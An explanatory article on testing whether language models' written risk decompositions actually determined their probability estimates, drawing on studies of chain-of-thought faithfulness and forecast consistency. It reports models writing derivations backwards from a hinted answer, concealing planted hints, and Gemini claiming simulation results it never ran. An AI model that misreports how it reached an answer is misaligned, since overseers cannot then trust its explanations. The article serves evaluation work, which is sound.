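# Testing whether an AI model's stated risk decomposition produced its risk estimate

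## What a stated risk decomposition is, and what makes it faithful

A risk decomposition splits the probability of an unwanted event into the probabilities of smaller events, with a rule for combining them. Engineers like this method for rare events such as reactor meltdowns because the pumps and generators involved fail often enough to count. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write decompositions too. Asked how likely a clinic is to lose its vaccines next year, a model will often give a percentage and a tree of causes. The model may have derived the percentage from the tree, or it may have reached the percentage some other way and written the tree to match. A reader who has only the finished answer cannot tell which.

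The *stated decomposition* is the tree, chain or list of factors that the model writes to support its estimate. Each probability or factor in it is a *component*. The final estimate is the *total*, and the *aggregation rule* is the arithmetic that turns the components into the total.

### Fault trees, event chains and odds updates

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works down to its causes. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees on a complex engineered system. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues then wrote the commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which became the standard text. NASA adopted the method late, and its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace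 Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantifying risk until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Logic gates join the causes. Under an AND gate every cause must occur, so the probabilities multiply. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough. The system escapes only if it escapes each cause separately, so the analyst multiplies the chances of escape and subtracts the result from one:

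AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

The running example is a vaccine store that loses its stock next year if a long power cut occurs, the backup supply fails, and staff do not rescue the stock. The backup fails if the generator does not start, its fuel runs out, or the transfer switch (which moves the load from the grid to the generator) fails.

- Stock lost next year (AND)
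  - Long power cut: 0.20
  - Backup fails (OR)
    - Generator does not start: 0.10
    - Fuel runs out: 0.05
    - Transfer switch fails: 0.02
  - Staff do not rescue the stock: 0.50

The OR gate gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.162 for the backup. The AND gate then gives a total of 0.20 × 0.162 × 0.50 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%. The total depends on the rule as well as the numbers. If the OR gate were an AND gate, so that the backup failed only when all three faults occurred together, the same components would give a total of one in 100,000.

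The AND formula requires each factor to be conditional on the ones before it. The 0.50 is therefore the chance that staff fail to rescue the stock given that the power is out and the backup has failed, perhaps at night in a storm that has closed the road. The rate at which staff miss an ordinary alarm would be the wrong number to use. The OR formula assumes that the faults are independent, and a flood that disables both the generator and the switch would violate that assumption. Without independence, the backup's failure probability could be between 0.10 (the largest single component) and 0.17 (the sum of all three), which would put the total between 1.0% and 1.7%.

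An event chain runs forward instead, from a first event through each step that has to follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model cyberattacks this way. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where the bar means "given that". Because a failure anywhere ends the attack, Murray and colleagues ask their estimators to condition each step only on the step before it.

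Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it. They work in odds, p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence equal the odds before it times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event is going to happen divided by the probability of seeing it if not. When the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the ratios simply multiply:

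posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose that 1% of comparable stores lose their stock in a year, which is odds of 1 to 99. An unreliable local grid doubles the odds, and a well-drilled staff multiplies them by 0.8. The new odds are 0.0162, and the probability is 1.6%. The fault tree gave the same total using different components and a different rule for combining them, so a decomposition that yields the total need not be the one that produced it.

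Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these multiplications into additions. The resulting *log-odds* scale also makes changes in small and large probabilities comparable. Going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70 in log-odds, about the same as going from 50% to 67%.

### Where language models now write them

Risk engineers were early to experiment. At the French utility EDF, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three components, two of which must work. Copilot left out one of the three pairs of failures that bring such a system down. If each component fails independently with probability 0.10, the omission lowers the system's failure probability from 2.8% to 1.9%. (A footnote added after publication reports that newer models got all the examples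 right at the first attempt.)

Language models have since drafted fault trees on a larger scale. For *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote three fault trees by hand, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123, and experts then reviewed the drafts. The trees average 140 nodes. They are meant to help technicians find faults, and their leaves hold repair instructions where a risk analyst would put probabilities, so the trees give no total risk estimate to test. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) uses language models to build a functional model of a reactor's coolant injection system from its technical documents. For diagnosis, the language model only interprets the user's question and calls a fixed algorithm, which makes the diagnosis by traversing the resulting graph.

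Forecasting agents, which search the web and then estimate the chance of a future event, usually offer something looser than a tree. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual pattern narrative aggregation, in which the agent collects evidence, weighs it in prose and attaches a probability without explicitly calculating it from the evidence. The paper proposes an odds-based system instead.

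The use closest to the vaccine store is a language model standing in for an expert. Quantitative risk models need many numbers, which traditionally come from a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, see an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and estimate again. For just one of Murray and colleagues' nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each expert would have had to supply 50 estimates, with uncertainty ranges and rationales. So the researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and collected its estimates. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also pairs a simulated Delphi study with a human one.

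In Murray and colleagues' set-up, software samples from the estimates for the risk factors and computes the overall risk, so the overall risk depends on those estimates by construction. Each estimate also has its own decomposition, because the prompt has the model break a benchmark task into steps, judge how hard the steps are, and reason its way to a value for one risk factor. No software computes that value from the steps and their difficulty, so it may not depend on them.

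Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for the whole panel to estimate the quantities that go into fault trees and similar structures. Their panels did well where they could check them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and the predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Lorenz and Fritz also write that the rationales and revision histories record what each estimate rests on. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the estimates depended on knowing which agents and benchmark were involved. When they withheld those names, the correlation on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Removing evidence in this way does not show whether the written rationales describe *how* the estimates depended on it.

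### Faithfulness, and three things it is not

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A stated risk decomposition is therefore *faithful* if its components and aggregation rule determined the model's total. This is a causal claim, so it has consequences a tester can look for. For example, if the vaccine tree is faithful, the model would have arrived at 4.4% instead of 1.6% if it had put the generator at 0.40 instead of 0.10.

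A decomposition can meet the standard without describing everything that happens inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper on the step-by-step reasoning that models write, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept an idealised causal account as long as it includes all the factors that mattered and relates them correctly.

A fault tree has an advantage over most explanations because anyone can compute with it. When an explanation can itself produce decisions, Jacovi and Goldberg call how well those decisions match the model's *fidelity*, and they count a mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. A match is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, as the base-rate calculation for the vaccine store showed.

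Three other virtues are easy to confuse with faithfulness. One is accuracy, which is how closely an estimate matches the world. Suppose the model really does multiply out the vaccine tree. The tree assumes that the local grid has a long power cut in one year out of five, but the true rate is three years out of five. The decomposition is faithful, but the total is too low by a factor of three. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers, because a wrong prediction also has an explanation.

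Probabilities are *coherent* if together they obey the laws of probability, whatever process produced them. A model might declare the three backup faults independent, add their probabilities anyway to get 0.17, and use that to calculate a total of 1.7%. Those numbers are slightly incoherent, even though the total did come from them.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60), alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it added the digits and carried the one. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the lookup.

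Expert review is of limited help in testing whether a stated decomposition is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who judge whether an explanation looks right are measuring plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. One cybersecurity expert read every value that Claude produced for Murray and colleagues, looking for implausible ones. This was a sensible check on the values, but it did not test how Claude produced them. Plausible explanations are commonly mistaken for faithful ones. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps reflect the model's real computation.

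Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation is strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counter-example. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. For example, when the generator gets worse, a model's total might move in the right direction but only half as far as the tree implies. A good result for vaccine stores also might not hold for cyberattacks.

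### Three ways to be unfaithful

The simplest failure is that the model did not compute the total from the components. It recalled or guessed the total, and the decomposition it wrote played no part. Barez and colleagues give a geometry example in which a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and in a later step adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without mentioning the change. The written 16 had no effect on the answer. A misplaced decimal point in the vaccine tree could also leave the total unchanged, which would suggest that the model had not computed the total from the tree.

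A subtler failure is the *fitted component*, whose value the model chose so that the decomposition would yield a total it already had in view. Suppose the prompt mentions that a consultant put the store's risk at 5%. The model keeps the backup at 0.162, then picks 0.40 for the power cut and 0.77 for the failed rescue so that the product comes to 5.0%. The arithmetic is correct, but the model worked backwards from the total. Lindsey and colleagues, as Barez and colleagues report it, found something very similar when they gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, and the trace of its internal computation showed it working back from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead there.

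The remaining possibility is an *omitted influence*, a factor that changed the total but is missing from the stated decomposition. For example, the manager who asks about the vaccine store might mention that she would rather not pay for a second generator, and the estimate might drop from 3% to 1.6% while the tree still refers only to fuel and switches. Models have a poor record of disclosing such influences. When Chen and colleagues planted answers in prompts in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues relay a caution that tests of this kind can overstate the problem.

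These failures can overlap. The consultant's 5% produces fitted components, and it is also an omitted influence if the model never mentions the consultant. The failures still need separate names because different tests detect them. Recomputing the total may expose a tree that played no part in the estimate, but a fitted tree will always pass that test.

Barez and colleagues address the same problems with four conditions for faithfulness. The steps must be causally relevant (changing them changes the answer), the conclusion must causally depend on them, the account must be complete, and the reasoning must be sound. The first two cover totals that the model did not compute from the components, and fitted components mainly violate the second. Completeness covers omitted influences. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report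 its bad reasoning truthfully, but a paragraph later they call all four conditions jointly necessary. The earlier remark seems right. Unsound arithmetic is a reason to distrust a total, and a faithful decomposition would let a reader find it.

### How a model writes, and what a tester can see

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate values researchers call *activations*. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can give different answers. Each complete answer is one *run*.

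The text of the tree can influence the total only if the model writes the tree first, because it then processes the components as it writes the total. Even in that order, nothing guarantees that the components affect the total. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, so it had more than one internal route to the answer.

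Written steps probably matter more when the task is too hard to do without them. The model then needs the text for its computation, and some researchers base their hopes for monitoring AI systems on this. Multiplying three probabilities is presumably near the easy end, while working through a tree of 140 nodes is much harder. But a better estimate doesn't show that the model used its decomposition, because models can be trained to solve some problems with the help of meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which apparently just gives them room for more computation.

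Many current models write out long reasoning before a polished answer, and the user may see only the answer. By the time such a model prints its fault tree, the hidden reasoning may already contain the total and perhaps two or three discarded trees. The printed tree is then a report of earlier work. The report may well be true, but its position above the printed total is no longer evidence of how the model reached the number. The argument that hard tasks need written steps applies to the hidden reasoning, not to the report.

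What a tester can do about all this depends on access.

| What the tester has | Tests this allows |
|---|---|
| Prompts and final answers | Recompute the total from the components; ask for a *forced answer*, an immediate estimate with no written reasoning; plant a total in the prompt; remove evidence or change details that ought not to matter |
| The reasoning text as well | Find where the total first appears; if the tester can also edit the text, change a component and let the model continue from there |
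| The activations as well | Train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information such as an early total from the activations; use *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what they cause |

The upper rows of the table do not cover some failures. When a model uses a shortcut like the one for 36 + 59, its written account is still consistent and correct, and Barez and colleagues conclude that only tests on the model's internals can detect the shortcut. Those tests require substantial resources, and the more detailed ones scale poorly to large models. They also need the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial models do not release.

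Tests on outputs are easy to repeat over hundreds of runs, but they are better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it. If a model regularly follows a planted total without mentioning it, its decompositions are unfaithful in at least those cases. If it does mention the planted total, the tester learns that the model disclosed one influence, but not whether the 0.10 for the generator affected the answer.

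## Checking whether the components combine to give the stated total

The easiest test requires only the model's finished answer. The tester applies the model's aggregation rule to its components and compares the result with the stated total. The vaccine tree gives 1.62%. If the model had stated a total of 3%, the tree as written could not have produced it.

### Recomputing the total

Some mismatches are harmless, such as those caused by rounding. If the model rounded every component to two decimal places, the unrounded values could give any total from 1.4% to 1.8%. A stated total of 1.7% would therefore not be concerning, but 3% would be.

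The model may also have used a slightly different rule from the one the tester expects. Engineers often reduce a fault tree to its minimal cut sets. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that these are the smallest sets of basic events that can together cause the top event. The vaccine tree has three, each containing the long power cut, the failed rescue and one of the three backup faults. Adding the probabilities of the three sets, a common shortcut when the probabilities are small, gives 1.7%. Cut sets also matter when the same event appears in two branches, because multiplying gate by gate can then count its probability twice.

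Arithmetic slips are usually identifiable. If the components multiply to 1.6%, a stated total of 16% or 0.16% suggests a misplaced decimal point, and the slip should appear in the model's working if the tester can see it. Slips also tend to vary from run to run, so ten runs that all miss by about the same amount need another explanation. A model that slipped while multiplying still used its decomposition to produce the total.

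If none of this accounts for the gap, the written rule did not produce the number. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe a clear case. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the results of two experiments on an unknown (and fictional) protein and asked for the probability of each of four candidates. The calculation involves an integral with no exact solution. The model set up the problem correctly and chose a sensible method, Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many random samples. It then reported results as if it had run the simulation, although it could not run code. It gave one candidate a probability of 0.85, when the correct figure was 0.26. When the researchers let it use Python, it wrote and ran the simulation and got 0.27.

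A match between the combined components and the stated total is much weaker evidence about how the model reached that total than a mismatch is, because components chosen to fit the total will always match it. Likewise, when a grade agrees with its unedited rubric scores, the scores may have been chosen to fit the grade.

Filbry and colleagues also measured how much seeing its earlier answers affects a model's consistency. They used 30 sets of related questions, based on a forecasting benchmark, to check three rules. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to one, a harder threshold should not be more likely than an easier one, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. When they asked each question in a new conversation, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave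 a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google.

The violation rates across conversations are probably too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation and sampled the answers with some randomness, so ordinary variation between runs must account for some of the violations. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asks whether courts will "block" some restrictions on mail-in ballots and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions, but a court can block a restriction without striking it down. The questions were the same in both settings, though, so the lower rate within a single conversation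 still shows that earlier answers make later ones more consistent with them.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. The excess in estimates of conjunctions (two things both happening) was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points larger in separate calls than in a joint prompt. This difference was below the study's threshold for an effect large enough to matter.

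### Asking for the total and the components separately

A stronger version of the check takes away the model's view of its other answers. The tester asks for the total in one conversation and for each component in a conversation of its own, then combines the components. The *residual* is the gap between the two results in log-odds:

r = logit(direct answer) − logit(recombined answer), where logit(p) is the log-odds of p

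Suppose a model, when asked directly, estimates the vaccine store's risk at 1.6%. In other conversations, it estimates a probability of 0.20 for a long power cut, 0.25 for the backup failing during such a cut, and 0.50 for staff failing to rescue the stock if both happen. These multiply to 2.5%. The residual is logit(0.016) − logit(0.025) = −4.12 + 3.66, or about −0.46, so the odds from the direct estimate are about 63% of the odds implied by the parts.

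The wording needs care. Each question about a component has to state its condition. The direct question also has to cover the same ground as the tree. "Will the store lose its stock next year?" includes theft and broken refrigerators, whereas the tree covers only power cuts. The full identity is

P(loss) = P(cut) × P(loss | cut) + P(no cut) × P(loss | no cut)

and the tree leaves out the second term. A positive residual may therefore mean only that the tree is missing some causes. A negative one, like the −0.46 here, has no such excuse, because adding causes can only raise the recombined answer.

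A large residual shows that the model's estimate depends on how the tester asks for it. It does not show whether the model, when it wrote a tree and a total together, derived the total from the components or adjusted the components to fit the total, but it makes this easier to investigate. If the combined answer is 2.5%, the components probably moved the model away from its direct estimate. If it is 1.6%, with the backup now at 0.16 instead of 0.25, the model may have lowered that component to fit its direct estimate.

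Researchers first used checks like this to judge forecasts whose outcomes nobody knew yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules by asking related questions separately. One rule requires that P(A) × P(B | A) equal P(A and B), and another extends this to a chain of three events. They measured violations by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and set their threshold at a violation as bad as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded that threshold on 41% of two-event chains built from questions on forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news articles.

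Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across forecasters, violations of the two-step rule correlated with the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes) at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. But making a forecaster more consistent on one rule did not reliably make it more accurate, or more consistent on the other rules. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of the ten checks.

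*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) later found the same pattern in newer models. The study asked 15 models about stock returns, with each question in its own session. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's incoherent answers varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although the two measures ranked the models similarly. Incoherence grew when the questions had richer logical connections, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to test a large tree. It also grew when the prompt told the study's main model, GPT-OSS-120B, to count past returns in each range and adjust from there, so prescribing a procedure does not guarantee coherent numbers.

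### How far apart the two answers are

The closest study to the vaccine example is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint that computes this residual for seven models. Potash's questions all involve something the model has to infer from records. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often two of them have been right before. Separate calls ask how likely the plant is to close, how likely it is that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless, and how likely closure would be in each case. The correct answers fit together:

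0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

There are four families of items:

- **Source** items are like the textile plant.
- **Diagnostic** items give an inspection log and ask about a machine that has one of three possible faults.
- **Causal** items give a table of counts and ask what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, whatever else was true of them.
- **HoVer** items adapt claims from a fact-checking dataset of that name. Language models split each claim into sub-claims and replaced the names with invented ones, so that the models under test could not answer from memory. The claim is true only if all its sub-claims are, which makes it an AND gate.

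Every item except the causal ones comes in two versions. One states every probability, and the other uses phrases like "usually" and leaves the model to supply the numbers. Since Potash generated the items from known probabilities, each has a correct answer to compare with the model's.

A residual can also come from instability. A model might give 30% to one wording of a question and 35% to another, and neither has to reflect a settled disagreement with its components. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings and separated the noise from what remained:

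persistent part = √(mean of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is the average residual for one item over its three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise left after averaging three wordings. If the model is noisy but otherwise coherent, the persistent part should be close to zero.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Average error when the residual exceeds 0.5: direct / recombined |
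|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | too few cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.75 / 1.09 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 1.15 / 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 1.68 / 1.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
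| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.89 / 1.41 |

All the figures are in log-odds. The persistent part can exceed the mean residual because it covers only some of the items and gives more weight to large values. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and recombined answers differed by less than two percentage points on average.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's stay away from zero however Potash words the question. DeepSeek is nearly exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

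The residuals are close to zero when a synthetic item states every number. They are largest on the HoVer items that describe probabilities in words, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These items are also the most like a risk estimate, because the model has to estimate its own probabilities for several things that must all be true. Haiku tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its parts implied, and Gemini a lower one, so no single correction would work for every model.

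A model that passes an easier check may still fail these harder ones. Every model's probabilities for the possible states of the hidden variable summed almost exactly to one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a similar gap in Jev, a model built to return probabilities for fixed choices. Jev did comparatively well at giving an event and its negation probabilities that sum to one. But when asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average.

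The residual can catch a wrong total even when every component is right, as one of Potash's causal items shows. The question was what share of 300 batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share among batteries that were actually charged slowly. That figure is too high because technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from the older production line, which did better in this set. In separate calls, DeepSeek gave the correct share for each line and the correct mix of lines, which combine to 0.605.

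Potash's items are synthetic or fictionalised, and the estimates of persistent incoherence rest on only 83 comparisons, so their intervals are wide. The correct answers to the main questions all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a range that excludes the vaccine store's 1.6% and most of the events that risk engineers worry about. The analysis also treats any answer below 0.01 as 0.01. A model could be coherent to within 0.08 on these items and much less coherent on rare events.

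### Which answer to trust

A large residual indicates error even if nobody knows the right answer. If the direct and recombined answers are 0.46 apart, at least one of them must be 0.23 or more from the truth. Potash found that, within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. Potash notes that part of this relationship is arithmetic.

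The relationship is less reliable for comparing forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested the same identity on their forecasters, and the correlation between violations and the Brier score ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and how they measured violations.

The residual also does not show which answer is wrong. When Gemini's residual exceeded 0.5, its recombined answer was nearer the truth in 64% of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was usually better, and DeepSeek's errors in these cases came mainly from its estimates of how likely each hidden state was. Grok's recombined answer was better slightly more often than its direct answer, and GLM's two answers were equally bad. Over all the items, the recombined answer was better only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, which casts some doubt on the common assumption that breaking a problem into parts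 improves the estimate.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found an even sharper split in a task unrelated to risk. Jev and a second model, Laya, sorted customer requests into 150 types, either directly or by way of ten broad categories. Going through the categories cut Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. A tester who finds a large residual therefore needs cases with known answers before preferring either the stated total or the one computed from the components.

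### Why the check weakens as models improve

The separate-conversation check relies on a difference between a model's direct answer and the total its components give. Suppose that a model has GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual of 0.08 on the vaccine store. If its direct answer is 1.6%, its components will give about 1.5% or 1.7%. When the same model writes out a tree with a total of 1.6%, that total matches both its direct answer and the tree's components, so nobody can tell from the numbers whether the tree contributed to the total.

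Models' forecasts seem to be becoming more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a small model's results on the ten consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues, before and after it was trained to forecast. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the rule that bounds the probability of two events both happening, although the model did worse on the negation check.

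Reasoning can make the arithmetic inside a tree reliable, so that recomputation finds a match, without making the model's separate judgments consistent. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning helps a great deal when a model is given all the numbers. In an easier version of the protein task, Gemma 4 31B gave the leading candidate 0.643 without reasoning and the correct value, 0.967, with it. Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made separately elicited answers agree. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, about 400 and 500 per answer, and when one wording of a question drew more reasoning than another, the residual was no smaller.

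Developers can also make a model's forecasts coherent after it has produced them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that often contradicted itself on related questions. Moving its numbers to a nearby consistent set removed every violation they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Training a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning and revise the related forecasts together removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Either method could be useful, but a tester who saw only the revised numbers would find them coherent and learn nothing about how the forecaster reached the originals. If code computes the total, recomputing it will also always give a match, but in that case the total does depend on the components.

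Some of the gap returns on harder questions. On the HoVer items that describe probabilities in words, the mean residual rises to 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5. If there is no gap even on hard questions, the tester has to create one, for example by changing a component to a value the model would not have chosen and checking whether the total changes to match.

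## Testing whether the total was settled before the decomposition was written

When a model's components always combine to give its stated total, a tester can ask for the total before the model writes any components. If the model puts the vaccine store's risk at 1.5% without a tree and 1.6% with one, it did not need to write the tree to get roughly that number. If it gives 6% without the tree and 1.6% with it, something about the longer answer lowered the estimate.

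### Forced answers

To get a forced answer, the tester asks for the risk as a single percentage and tells the model to write nothing before it. A reasoning model may think first anyway, so the tester has to turn its reasoning off. With an open model, the tester can also insert an empty reasoning block, after which the model answers directly. In the other arm of the test, the model gets the same question and writes its decomposition before the total.

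Each arm needs many runs, say 30, because a single pair of answers could agree or differ by chance. Suppose the median is 1.5% for the forced answers and 1.6% for the totals that follow a tree. The difference is 0.07 in log-odds, less than half the noise that rewording a question produced in the steadiest model Potash tested. If the forced median is 6% instead, the odds with the tree are about a quarter of the odds without it. That is a difference of 1.37 in log-odds, which noise is unlikely to explain.

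The forced answers and the totals written after a tree can have the same median but different spreads. For example, the forced answers might range from 0.5% to 5%, while the totals written after a tree all fall between 1.4% and 1.8%. Writing the tree would then have made the model's answer much more consistent. The tester can compare one half of the forced answers with the other half to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

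### Cutting the reasoning short

A graded version of the test shows when the total appears. The tester cuts a complete answer after its first sentence and makes the model give a total immediately, then does the same after the second sentence, the third, and so on. This produces a series of totals that ends with the one the model actually gave.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the method, which they called *early answering*, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

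That model is long out of date, but one finding is still a useful warning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet only the algebra answers depended on it more. The form of the reasoning also mattered. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), answers settled later when the model worked through sub-questions separately.

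Some studies save time by reading only the first token of each early answer, but 1.6% and 16% can begin with the same token. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, had to discard reasoning in which two different answers started with the same token. For risk estimates, letting the model write out the full percentage is safer. The tester also has to decide how close two totals must be to count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.2 in log-odds, for example, anything from 1.3% to 1.9% would match 1.6%.

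### How early a reasoning model's answer appears

Recent measurements vary widely with the type of question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared exam questions that mostly require recall with graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 usually matched its final answer from the start of its reasoning. On the science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. In one recall example, a probe measured the model's confidence at over 90% before any reasoning, and the model then went through all four options three times without changing that confidence. Probes could also read the final answer earlier in larger models, so early matches will probably become more common as models improve.

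Numeric questions are closer to a risk estimate, and the answers to them usually change during the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning from several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. The answer stayed the same throughout on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, but on only 8% to 31% of numeric ones. The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B's answers change on only 32% of questions, includes tasks such as choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changes. The same model's answer changed on about three-quarters of numeric questions, even after the researchers filtered out brief flips.

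On numeric questions, the raw answers switched 7 to 14 times on average. When Datta and colleagues counted only switches to answers that lasted several sentences, the average fell to between one and three. A tester who cuts the reasoning at just one place could easily record a number that the model would have dropped a sentence later.

Models sometimes change their answers later than that. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret logical words, EXAONE-Deep took "some" to mean "some but not all" in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in only 17.9% by the end. Another model in the study often gave no valid answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short. If a tester drops such runs, the remaining ones may not be typical.

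Scalena and colleagues tried to find the sentence at which a model commits to its answer. They cut the reasoning of three models after each sentence and looked for the largest jump in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so the answer seemed to settle abruptly. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, while Gemma 4 26B often settled after only 13% to 23%. The researchers excluded questions that the model got right without reasoning, and including them would make the average answer settle earlier.

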